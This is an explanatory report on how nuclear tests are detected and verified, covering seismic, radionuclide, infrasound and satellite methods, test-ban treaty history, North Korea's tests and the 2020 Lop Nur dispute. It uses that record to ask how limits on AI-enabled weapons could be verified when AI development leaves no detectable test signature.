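# Nuclear Test Detection and the Lack of a Detectable Test in Military AI Development

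## Background: test bans and AI-enabled weapons

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device to find out how it performs or to show others that it works. At least eight states carried out 2,056 such explosions between 1945 and 2017, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a December 2025 paper from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, the sea or the air, and it may release radioactive gas. These signals, which make up its test signature, cross borders, so instruments in other countries can record them. Treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 restrict nuclear testing, and their parties have relied on the test signature to detect violations.

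Software testing produces no signal like that of a nuclear explosion. Engineers develop much of the artificial intelligence in modern weapons on computers, and a successful trial in a data centre looks the same from outside the building as routine computing. An agreement to limit military AI therefore could not simply copy the nuclear test bans. Which parts it could copy depends on what the bans prohibit, how states check compliance, and what an AI-enabled weapon is.

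### Why states explode nuclear devices

Most nuclear tests have been used to develop new weapons or modernise old ones. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide that the United Nations' disarmament research institute produced for diplomats, describes how more advanced designs need more tests. The simplest bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Its designers test it to check the ignition mechanism and measure the yield, the energy released by the explosion, in tonnes or kilotons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, the merging of light nuclei. Fusion requires a temperature of around 100 million degrees, which only a fission explosion can produce in a weapon, so every hydrogen bomb contains a smaller fission device, the primary, to set it off. Schmalberger wrote that developing an efficient and reliable primary takes several tests, and that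 reducing its size and weight or producing weapons of different yields takes many more.

Other tests had narrower aims, such as measuring how blast, radiation and the electromagnetic pulse affect equipment, or checking that warheads were safe. The "one-point" safety standard requires that if a warhead's high explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT is no more than one in a million.

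When Schmalberger wrote, there was already a dispute over whether old warheads need test explosions to stay reliable. Supporters of testing credited it with finding 75 per cent of the reliability problems in the American stockpile. Yet only 0.4 per cent of American explosions between 1945 and 1986 were meant to check reliability. Both figures can be right, since a test done for another purpose may reveal a fault, but the second makes it hard to argue that testing was mainly for maintenance.

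Nuclear tests can also serve political purposes. The Arms Control Association notes that India used its 1974 explosion to demonstrate a nuclear capability. In May 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed a "rapid test" as a way to pressure Russia and China in arms talks.

### What the three treaties prohibit

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, but in 1962 and 1963 Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections each would accept. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal, and testing moved underground. Of the 2,056 explosions on record, 1,528 took place underground.

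The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, capped underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not enter into force until 1990. A cap is harder to verify than a ban because observers must measure the yield of a nuclear explosion as well as show that one took place.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, everywhere and at any yield. The main negotiating states interpret this as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. "Subcritical" experiments, which produce no such reaction, remain legal, as does designing a warhead on a computer. Because the treaty bans only explosions, it lets states keep their weapons knowledge, laboratories and existing warheads.

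Improved detection explains a good deal of how the test bans widened, and the quarrel over inspections in 1963 fits that explanation. But Schmalberger wrote that, after three decades of talks, it had become apparent that the verification issue could also hide a lack of political will. This caution applies to any later arms control debate.

### Where the test ban stands

Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) by the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban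 treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty's sensors are already running, and its signatories have a duty under international law not to defeat its purpose. The five permanent members of the Security Council acknowledged this duty in 2016. But nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

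New START, the last treaty limiting the size of the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped the number of strategic nuclear weapons on each side. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* contrasts this with a test ban, which limits the quality of weapons because states use test explosions to verify performance, reliability, safety and yield. It calls the worldwide moratorium on testing the one meaningful constraint that remains, though the moratorium does not stop a state from building more warheads of a type it has already tested.

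The moratorium is under strain. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", and he then accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both deny it, Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested that Trump meant experiments without a nuclear explosion. Early in 2026 the United States accused China specifically of a secret test at the Lop Nur site in June 2020. China called this "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for renewed American testing, according to Singh (2026) in *US says it conducted experiment*.

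No explosion has followed so far. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Later that month Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and said that Russia still observed its own, according to the state outlet RT's *Захарова* (2026). In November the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the newspaper Kommersant that a test by any one country could start a "domino effect" that could run out of control, according to a Chinese summary of the interview by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织* (2026).

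### Monitoring, verification and inspection

Monitoring means collecting data about what a state does. Verification, a term people often use interchangeably with monitoring, means using that data and any other available evidence to judge whether the state has kept its promise. Besides sensors, verification needs an agreed definition of a breach, a way to ask for explanations, and usually a way to inspect on site.

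The Lop Nur dispute shows that a monitoring network can detect an event without providing enough data to establish its cause. The CTBTO collects data through its International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radioactivity stations, with 307 of a planned 337 facilities certified. On 22 June 2020, the network recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in the area concerned. Floyd said in a CTBTO (2026) statement that the IMS can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more. These two events were far smaller, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Floyd added that the treaty provides ways to settle such a dispute, but only once it enters into force.

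A second distinction is where the monitoring takes place. Remote monitoring is done from orbit or from outside the territory of the state under suspicion. Much of it relies on what arms control treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems used to check compliance with a treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that these are more sensitive than the IMS in some regions, and that once the test ban treaty is in force, its members could consider this information when deciding whether to inspect.

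Inspection brings people and instruments to the site. The 1996 treaty has detailed rules for it, in a part of its protocol separate from the rules on the monitoring network. The CTBTO continues to rehearse inspections and is due to hold a large field exercise in Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026). A neutron detector beside an underground experiment can show whether a chain reaction sustained itself, which is the legal line, while a seismometer a thousand kilometres away may not even distinguish a very small explosion from an earthquake. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. More recently, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie,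 2026) reported that the Trump administration is pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

Inspectors need a government's consent to enter its country, but other states can monitor seismic waves from a nuclear test without that consent. This is why the test signature has mattered so much between states that do not trust each other.

### What an AI-enabled weapon is

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon or military system in which trained software performs some functions, such as navigation or target selection. The term covers very different systems. Trained software gets its behaviour from examples. To make a program recognise tanks, engineers run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers over many thousands of pictures until its answers are right, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like.

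One example of an AI-enabled weapon is a small attack drone with a camera, an explosive charge and an onboard computer. Its software searches the video for shapes it has learned to recognise as military vehicles, picks one, and steers the drone into it. The drone can continue its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The AI runs on the munition itself, and a software mistake can make the drone hit the wrong vehicle without a person checking the target first.

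A targeting aid for staff officers is software used at headquarters. It combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications into a list of suspected targets, perhaps ranked by priority. An officer accepts or rejects each target and passes the accepted ones to an artillery battery or an air squadron, which attacks them with ordinary munitions. The software changes how many targets a headquarters can find in a day and how carefully anyone examines each one.

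Large general-purpose models answer questions and write computer code for civilian customers. A military staff might use one to summarise intelligence reports, compare plans of attack or draft orders. The model then becomes part of a military system through use, even if its makers did not design it for war. The copy used to plan an operation may be nearly identical to the one a student uses for an essay. Calling such a model a "weapon" stretches the word, but leaving it out would exclude software that may influence a campaign more than any single drone.

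Of these three, only the drone, as described, can operate in autonomous mode, meaning that it selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further human action. The targeting aid would be autonomous only if someone connected its list directly to the guns. "AI-enabled" is thus a much wider category than "autonomous", and a rule on autonomous weapons may not cover most AI-enabled ones.

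Autonomous mode is also a way of operating a machine, and the same airframe can fly with or without it. Under remote control, a pilot watches the drone's video and steers it all the way to the target. With a common form of assistance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. This falls short of autonomous mode as defined here, because a human still selects the target. After a change of setting or a software update, the same aircraft with the same camera and charge may select its own target. A photograph of it on the runway would not show which mode it was going to use. A nuclear test ban does not face quite the same problem, because it prohibits explosions, and an explosion large enough to matter can usually be detected.

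The remaining questions are which controls on military AI could work without a detectable test, and whether field trials could substitute for one. Armies still have to fly drones over a range, at sea or in combat before they trust them, and satellites can observe at least some of those places. It is much less clear whether satellites could observe enough to support a treaty.

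## How a nuclear explosion is detected from far away

After detecting that something happened, a distant observer still has to identify what kind of event it was and attribute it to whoever was responsible. The Lop Nur events of 2020 were detected but not identified.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by an American scientific advisory body, treats locating an explosion as a further step after detecting it. A good location is often enough to establish who was responsible. An explosion under a mountain was almost certainly set off by the state that controls the mountain, while one over the open ocean could have been set off by anyone with a ship or an aircraft. Under the 1996 treaty, the CTBTO detects and locates events and passes on the data, and member states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion and who caused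 it.

### The signals and what each one proves

Seismic waves are the main evidence of an underground test. The explosion sends a pressure pulse into the surrounding rock, and its energy travels through the Earth's interior as body waves and along the surface as surface waves. The fastest body waves, called P-waves, push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves shake it sideways and move at about 60 per cent of the speed. P-waves lose little strength between roughly 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, so seismometers can monitor a large country from outside its borders. Stations within 1,600 kilometres can detect weaker explosions, but the waves that reach them are harder to interpret because they have crossed the crust and upper mantle, the most uneven part of the Earth.

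In 1958, American seismometers could already register ground movements of one or two millionths of a millimetre, according to a secret report that James Lay, an official of the National Security Council, circulated that spring (Lay (1958), *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). Where the ground allowed, each station had its instruments at four points along a two-mile line. A wave from far away comes up almost vertically and reaches all four points together, while local noise travels sideways and reaches them at different times. Adding the four records roughly doubles the signal relative to the noise. Many stations in today's network work on the same principle. A seismic record cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, and mining companies set off several million tons of chemical explosives every year.

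The best proof that an explosion was nuclear is radioactive material. Fission leaves behind lighter nuclei, many of them radioactive. A bomb in the open air scatters these as particles, which the wind carries away. Monitoring stations pump air through filters and measure the radiation from the particles they catch. An underground test traps most of the particles, but radioactive xenon is harder to contain because it is a noble gas and does not react with the rock. It can escape through cracks straight away, or seep out over weeks as changes in air pressure draw it upwards. One form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so stations have days or weeks to detect it.

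Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the amounts of different xenon isotopes, which are variants of the element with different nuclear masses. A bomb produces them in different proportions from a reactor, and because each isotope decays at its own known rate, analysts can also use the proportions to estimate roughly when the explosion took place. They estimate where it took place by running a weather model backwards from the station. This usually identifies only a broad region, and seismic data give a much more precise location. The CTBTO calculated around 2011 that the chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days was about 97 per cent for a test in the atmosphere and 88 per cent for one underground. The underground figure assumes that a tenth of the xenon escapes promptly, which a careful tester would try to prevent.

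An explosion in the air also produces infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which sensitive microphones can record at great distances. At the American stations of the 1950s, four microphones stood at the corners of a square six to ten miles across, and the order in which the wave reached them gave its direction. Each microphone took in air through a pipe 1,000 feet long with an opening every five feet, so gusts of wind at different points along the pipe largely cancelled out. By 2011, with 42 of 60 planned infrasound stations in use, the IMS could detect a 1-kiloton explosion over about 80 per cent of the Earth's surface. Meteors and volcanoes also produce infrasound, so the signal is more reliable for establishing when and where an event happened than what caused it.

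Sound travels even further in water. In much of the deep ocean, sound moves most slowly in a layer called the SOFAR channel, and sound that leaves this layer bends back into it. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) in the channel can detect explosions thousands of kilometres away. The IMS's underwater-sound network has only six hydrophone stations and five island seismometers, but it can detect an explosion of less than one ton of TNT in most of the open ocean. The gas bubble from an underwater explosion expands and contracts repeatedly as it rises, which leaves a repeating pattern in the recording. Hydrophones cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, but this matters little in practice because large chemical explosions at sea are extremely rare and a nuclear one would release a great deal of radioactivity.

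Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion in the air by its double flash of light. The shock wave is at first so hot that it glows. As it expands, it cools and dims but still hides the hotter fireball behind it. Once the shock wave has cooled enough to become transparent, the fireball shines through and the light rises again, for longer. For a bomb of a few kilotons, the whole pattern lasts well under a second, and hardly anything in nature produces a similar one. Attribution can still fail, as it did after an American satellite recorded a double flash over the far southern ocean in September 1979. No state has ever claimed responsibility, and specialists have argued since about whether it was a test.

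The United States carries its flash detectors on GPS and missile-warning satellites, along with sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion. These are national technical means, and the IMS has no satellites of its own. The pulse marks the moment of the explosion, whereas the seismic wave starts only when the blast reaches the ground. In the 1950s, American analysts used the time between the two to work out how high above the ground a Soviet bomb had exploded.

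### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Seismologists document more than 600 earthquakes a day, so identifying an underground explosion is largely a matter of ruling out earthquakes. They can rule out many by depth. Nobody can put a bomb 10 kilometres down, so an event that is definitely deeper than that is almost certainly natural. Seismologists measure depth using an echo. Part of the P-wave travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and reaches the distant station after the direct wave. The delay between the two is longer when the source is deeper.

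Seismologists use a different method to distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions, comparing types of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and makes strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong S-waves and surface waves. Seismologists calculate a body-wave magnitude (mb) from the P-waves and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from the surface waves. If a shallow earthquake and an underground explosion have the same mb, the earthquake normally has the higher Ms.

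The surface-wave comparison works only if the surface waves rise above the background noise, and those from small events may not. For small events, seismologists use stations within 1,600 kilometres and compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies. The National Research Council reported that this could identify explosions as small as a few tons in broad regions of the world, though S-waves fade quickly in places such as the Middle East, which makes identification harder there. The CTBTO's surface-wave criteria nearly screened out North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as earthquakes, and the organisation adopted new criteria in 2010.

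### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude also gives an estimate of yield, through a formula fitted to past explosions:

mb = a + b log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a depends mainly on how well the rocks between the explosion and the stations carry P-waves, and b describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. For hard rock in regions that carry the waves well, such as eastern Kazakhstan and Lop Nur, the National Research Council gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75.

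For 1 kiloton, log10(1) is 0, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty, log10(150) is about 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. A 150-fold increase in yield adds only about 1.6 units of magnitude, so an error of just 0.2 in magnitude changes the yield estimate by a factor of about 1.85.

The constants also differ from place to place. The rocks around the Nevada test site absorb more of the waves, so a is only 4.05 there, and 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of 5.68. If an American analyst had applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan, the calculation would have given about 510 kilotons, and a legal test would have looked like a gross violation.

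The value of b also depends on depth. The figure of 0.75 comes from a period when testers buried bigger bombs deeper to contain the radioactivity. For explosions of different sizes at the same depth, b is 1.0. All of this assumes that the bomb sits tightly in the rock. A large cavity around it would weaken the signal.

### The first Soviet test

Radioactivity revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying special filters, and technicians later found radioactive traces on them. This was the American detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of declassified records on the case. After more flights and laboratory work, the Air Force's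 detection office concluded that somebody had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

A Navy laboratory reached much the same conclusion from rainwater. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall that their team collected rain from 1,000-square-foot aluminium roofs in Alaska and Washington. They added aluminium sulphate, which waterworks use to make fine particles clump together and sink, and analysed the sediment. The proportions of isotopes showed that the explosion had probably occurred no earlier than 24 August, and the sediment contained plutonium.

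The Air Force's chief of staff could place the explosion only over "the Asiatic land mass", so attributing it to the Soviet Union depended both on the debris and on the fact that no other government there was in a position to build a bomb. Sound played no part at the time, because analysts found the test's weak acoustic signals in the records of two stations only when they re-examined them later.

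### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By 1958 the United States had placed a network of seismic, acoustic and radio stations around the Soviet Union. The report that Lay circulated estimated that the network would detect and identify 90 to 100 per cent of tests of 10 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union and China, if they took place near the surface or in the air up to 50,000 feet. It would detect underground explosions of the same size just as reliably, but could not identify them as nuclear.

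That summer, scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to design a network that could police a test ban. The design was based mainly on seismology. To distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the direction of the first motion in a seismic record. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on every side, while an earthquake pushes it towards some stations and pulls it away from others. The experts therefore wanted at least five stations, well spread around any event, to receive a clear signal from it.

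The Western delegation calculated that detecting explosions of 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, the West then suggested designing the network for 5 kilotons instead. For explosions of that size, the Soviet side calculated 130 stations and the West 160 to 170. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure, and about ten ships brought the total to 170 to 180 control posts. Some 15 to 20 of these would have been on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff.

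Even this network would have left some events of 5 kilotons or more unidentified. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives estimates ranging from 20 a year, by the Soviets, to 100 a year, by the Americans. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events, and the Soviet delegation agreed to this in principle. Scoville thought this was the delegation's most important concession.

The seismic conclusions rested on weak evidence from a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected it, then revised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. That record showed many other wiggles of about the same size within 24 hours.

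### Two formulas for the same explosions

In October 1958, the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapons and safety tests, seven of them underground. Five of these seven produced significant seismic waves. From the new data, American seismologists concluded that small underground explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought a few months earlier.

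Soviet and American scientists argued over these data in Geneva in November and December 1959. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth examined the verbatim records of the meetings (*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). The Americans fitted the magnitudes with M = 3.65 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and arrived at M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the first formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the second gives 4.2.

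Half a unit of magnitude mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised the estimate to 25,000, and the Soviet scientists lowered it to 3,000. Every scientist at the talks sided with his own government, including Americans who favoured a test ban. The data were limited enough to support both interpretations, and Barth found no sign that the Americans had instructions to disagree or that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

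Later measurements favour the Soviet formula at low yields. The modern constant for Nevada, 4.05, is closer to the Soviet 4.2 than to the American 3.65, although the magnitude scales of 1959 do not match today's exactly. The American formula was further off for a test in Kazakhstan, where the constant is 4.45. The American scientists used explosions in Nevada, where the rock weakens the signal, to judge how well they could monitor the Soviet Union, because they had no Soviet underground tests to work from.

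### Three inspections or seven

The main dispute in the political talks was how many inspections each side would allow on its territory each year. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, and renewed it in December 1962. By then the American figure had dropped to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 it fell to seven. The Soviet Union would not go above three. A New Zealand newspaper reported in April that Britain and the United States had proposed a fixed total, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

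The 1958 American report had estimated that, even with about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, 35 unidentified events of 5 kilotons or more would need investigating each year. Seven inspections a year would have covered one in five of these events, and three about one in twelve. Either number could only deter cheating, by leaving a country testing in secret unsure which events the inspectors would choose.

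Automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", looked like a way around the problem. Khrushchev suggested three on Soviet territory. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that all three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, so stations there would help detect events but would be less useful for identifying some of them as earthquakes. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, where most of the earthquakes occurred. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three, but the number of inspections did not change.

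When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the negotiators turned at once to what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty and initialled it ten days later. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

The treaty thus banned tests roughly where observers could identify them without entering the country, and permitted them elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American government's position that spring, which was that outsiders could detect tests in the air and the oceans, but a state could conceal underground tests below 5 kilotons. The newspaper added that recent advances in seismology made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

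The treaty's bans did not exactly match what could be detected. It banned explosions in space, which the 1958 conference had discussed only in theory, and the United States launched its first satellites for detecting them in October 1963, days after the treaty entered into force. The difficulty of verification was also not the only reason underground tests stayed legal. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, and a complete ban would have ended that work.

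### Building and testing a global network

Seismologists spent the next three decades reducing the need to enter a country to check for tests. In a 1969 study, experts from ten countries concluded that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor underground tests effectively. They found that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, while those below 1 kiloton were difficult to detect.

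Occasional meetings of experts in Geneva produced little. After one in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that the work needed a permanent body. In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral states, and they met for 20 years, mostly without a treaty to work for.

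At first, analysts at each station read the seismograms by eye and sent arrival times and amplitudes by telex over the world's weather network, at about 80 bits a second. The group held its first global trial in 1984, using mainly these summaries. In the second, in 1991, stations also sent complete recordings, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed. The third trial began in January 1995 with one prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, so a prototype of the seismic network was already running when the 1996 treaty set out its monitoring network. More than 50 countries took part in the trial, and the centre had catalogued 99,212 events by the time it ended in February 2000. The centre's software then moved to the CTBTO in Vienna, as Console describes.

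The United States and the Soviet Union meanwhile disagreed about whether Soviet tests were exceeding 150 kilotons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's specialists bring instruments to its test site and measure one underground explosion. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could then check the disputed constant a against a yield measured without it. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment relied on the kind of access that Khrushchev had refused in 1963. The National Research Council cites it as a precedent for letting one state monitor another's subcritical experiments.

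### The record on North Korea

North Korea's six declared tests, between 2006 and 2017, are the best evidence of how the IMS performs. The network was only about 60 per cent complete on 9 October 2006, when 22 of its seismic stations recorded the first test at magnitude 4.1, with waves that clearly came from an explosion. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon-133, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The United States had already found radioactive debris in air samples from 11 October.

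North Korea's 2009 test was larger, at magnitude 4.5, and 61 stations recorded it, but nobody reported any radioactive gas. A bigger explosion may be easier to contain because it can squeeze the surrounding rock into a tighter seal. North Korea had announced a nuclear test and the seismic evidence of an explosion was strong, but the American director of national intelligence said only that the country had "probably" conducted one.

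In February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, and member states had the data before North Korea announced it. Stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia later detected radioactive xenon. The CTBTO located the 2006 test to within 880 square kilometres, the 2009 test to within 265 and the 2013 test to within 181, according to the Arms Control Association. The 1996 treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so an inspection could have covered any of these areas if the treaty had been in force.

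North Korea's nuclear tests were relatively easy to detect and attribute. Natural earthquakes above magnitude 4 occur there only once every few years, and China, Japan and South Korea all run dense seismic networks nearby. The government also announced its tests, which confirmed who was responsible. A small explosion in a region with many earthquakes would be much harder to prove if the state responsible denied it.

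The network also detected both tests of 2016 and, on 3 September 2017, the largest of the six. According to WBGO (2017), an American public radio station, the network's first analysis used 36 seismic stations, and more than 100 recorded the event. The CTBTO put the magnitude at 6.1 and the US Geological Survey at 6.3. With the hard-rock constants, 6.1 corresponds to about 160 kilotons and 6.3 to about 290. A later estimate by Yao and colleagues, listed on a researcher's page (core-man, *North Korea Nuclear Tests*), is 109 ± 49 kilotons. Nobody doubted that North Korea had conducted a nuclear test, but the yield remained uncertain by a factor of two or more.

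## Where nuclear test detection reaches its limit

A state that wanted to hide a nuclear test would explode a much smaller device than North Korea did, perhaps in a large underground cavity that weakens the seismic waves. The United States accuses China of doing this at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020.

### The 500-tonne figure

In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that the IMS had a 90 per cent chance of detecting explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world if the bomb was packed tightly in rock. A state that used a cavity to muffle the blast in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would still have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10 per cent. A slightly more cautious 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences put the limit for confident detection and identification at 1 kiloton worldwide, and at about 100 tonnes for hard rock in many regions,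 according to Christopher Ford (2026) in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. Ford was a senior State Department arms control official in the first Trump administration.

The CTBTO's present threshold for identifying an explosion is about 500 tonnes, or a magnitude of about 4.2 with the hard-rock constants. This fits the CTBTO's catalogue fairly well. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, examined the more than 5,000 events catalogued in a wide area around Lop Nur since 2003. He estimated that the list is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 and misses many real events below that.

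The limit varies from place to place. Near an old test site, analysts can compare a new record with those of known explosions. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that two experts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory wrote in 2020 that this might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less. The limit also depends on how it is defined. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) describe a detection threshold, the size at which enough stations record an event to locate it, and a monitoring threshold, the size of the largest event that could have gone undetected in a region. A government worried about cheating needs to know the monitoring threshold.

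### Decoupling

When a bomb packed tightly into rock explodes, it crushes and cracks the rock around it, and much of the shock travels outwards as seismic waves. If the same bomb explodes in the middle of a large cavity, most of its energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The walls are pushed less hard, so the seismic waves are much weaker. This effect is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is the explosion's real yield divided by the yield estimated from its seismic waves.

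The best-known measurement of how much a cavity weakens an explosion's seismic waves comes from two American nuclear tests in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. The first, Salmon, took place in October 1964, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and left a cavity in the salt. In December 1966 the United States exploded Sterling, which had a yield of 380 tonnes, inside that cavity. Its seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those of the same explosion packed tightly into salt. To a distant seismologist, it would have looked like an explosion of 5 to 6 tonnes.

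The factor of 70 is the highest on record. Liang reports that the National Research Council expected a factor of 20 to 40 for cavities in harder rock. Tunnel-shaped cavities weaken the signal less, and Kitov gives a factor of around 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in them. He also describes a Soviet test in a salt cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, that seismic stations outside the country did not detect.

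Decoupling is risky for the tester. Workers have to dig the cavity and dispose of the rock, and satellites may observe this work. Radioactive gas can escape through cracks in hard rock even when the seismic signal is too weak to detect. The tester also cannot be sure in advance how much a cavity will weaken the seismic waves, and the National Research Council considered predicting this a difficult technical problem.

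### The accusation against China

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted a yield-producing nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", but he did not give a yield for the 2020 event. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

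The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. He added that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He also ruled out an earthquake and said that the data did not fit a mining blast, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

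Floyd issued another statement that day, giving the time (09:18 UTC) and locations (40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E) of the two small events that the IMS had recorded 12 seconds apart. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned these events eleven days earlier. The two statements do not contradict each other, since the network can record an event without being able to identify it as an explosion, but few readers of the first would have guessed that the network had recorded a signal.

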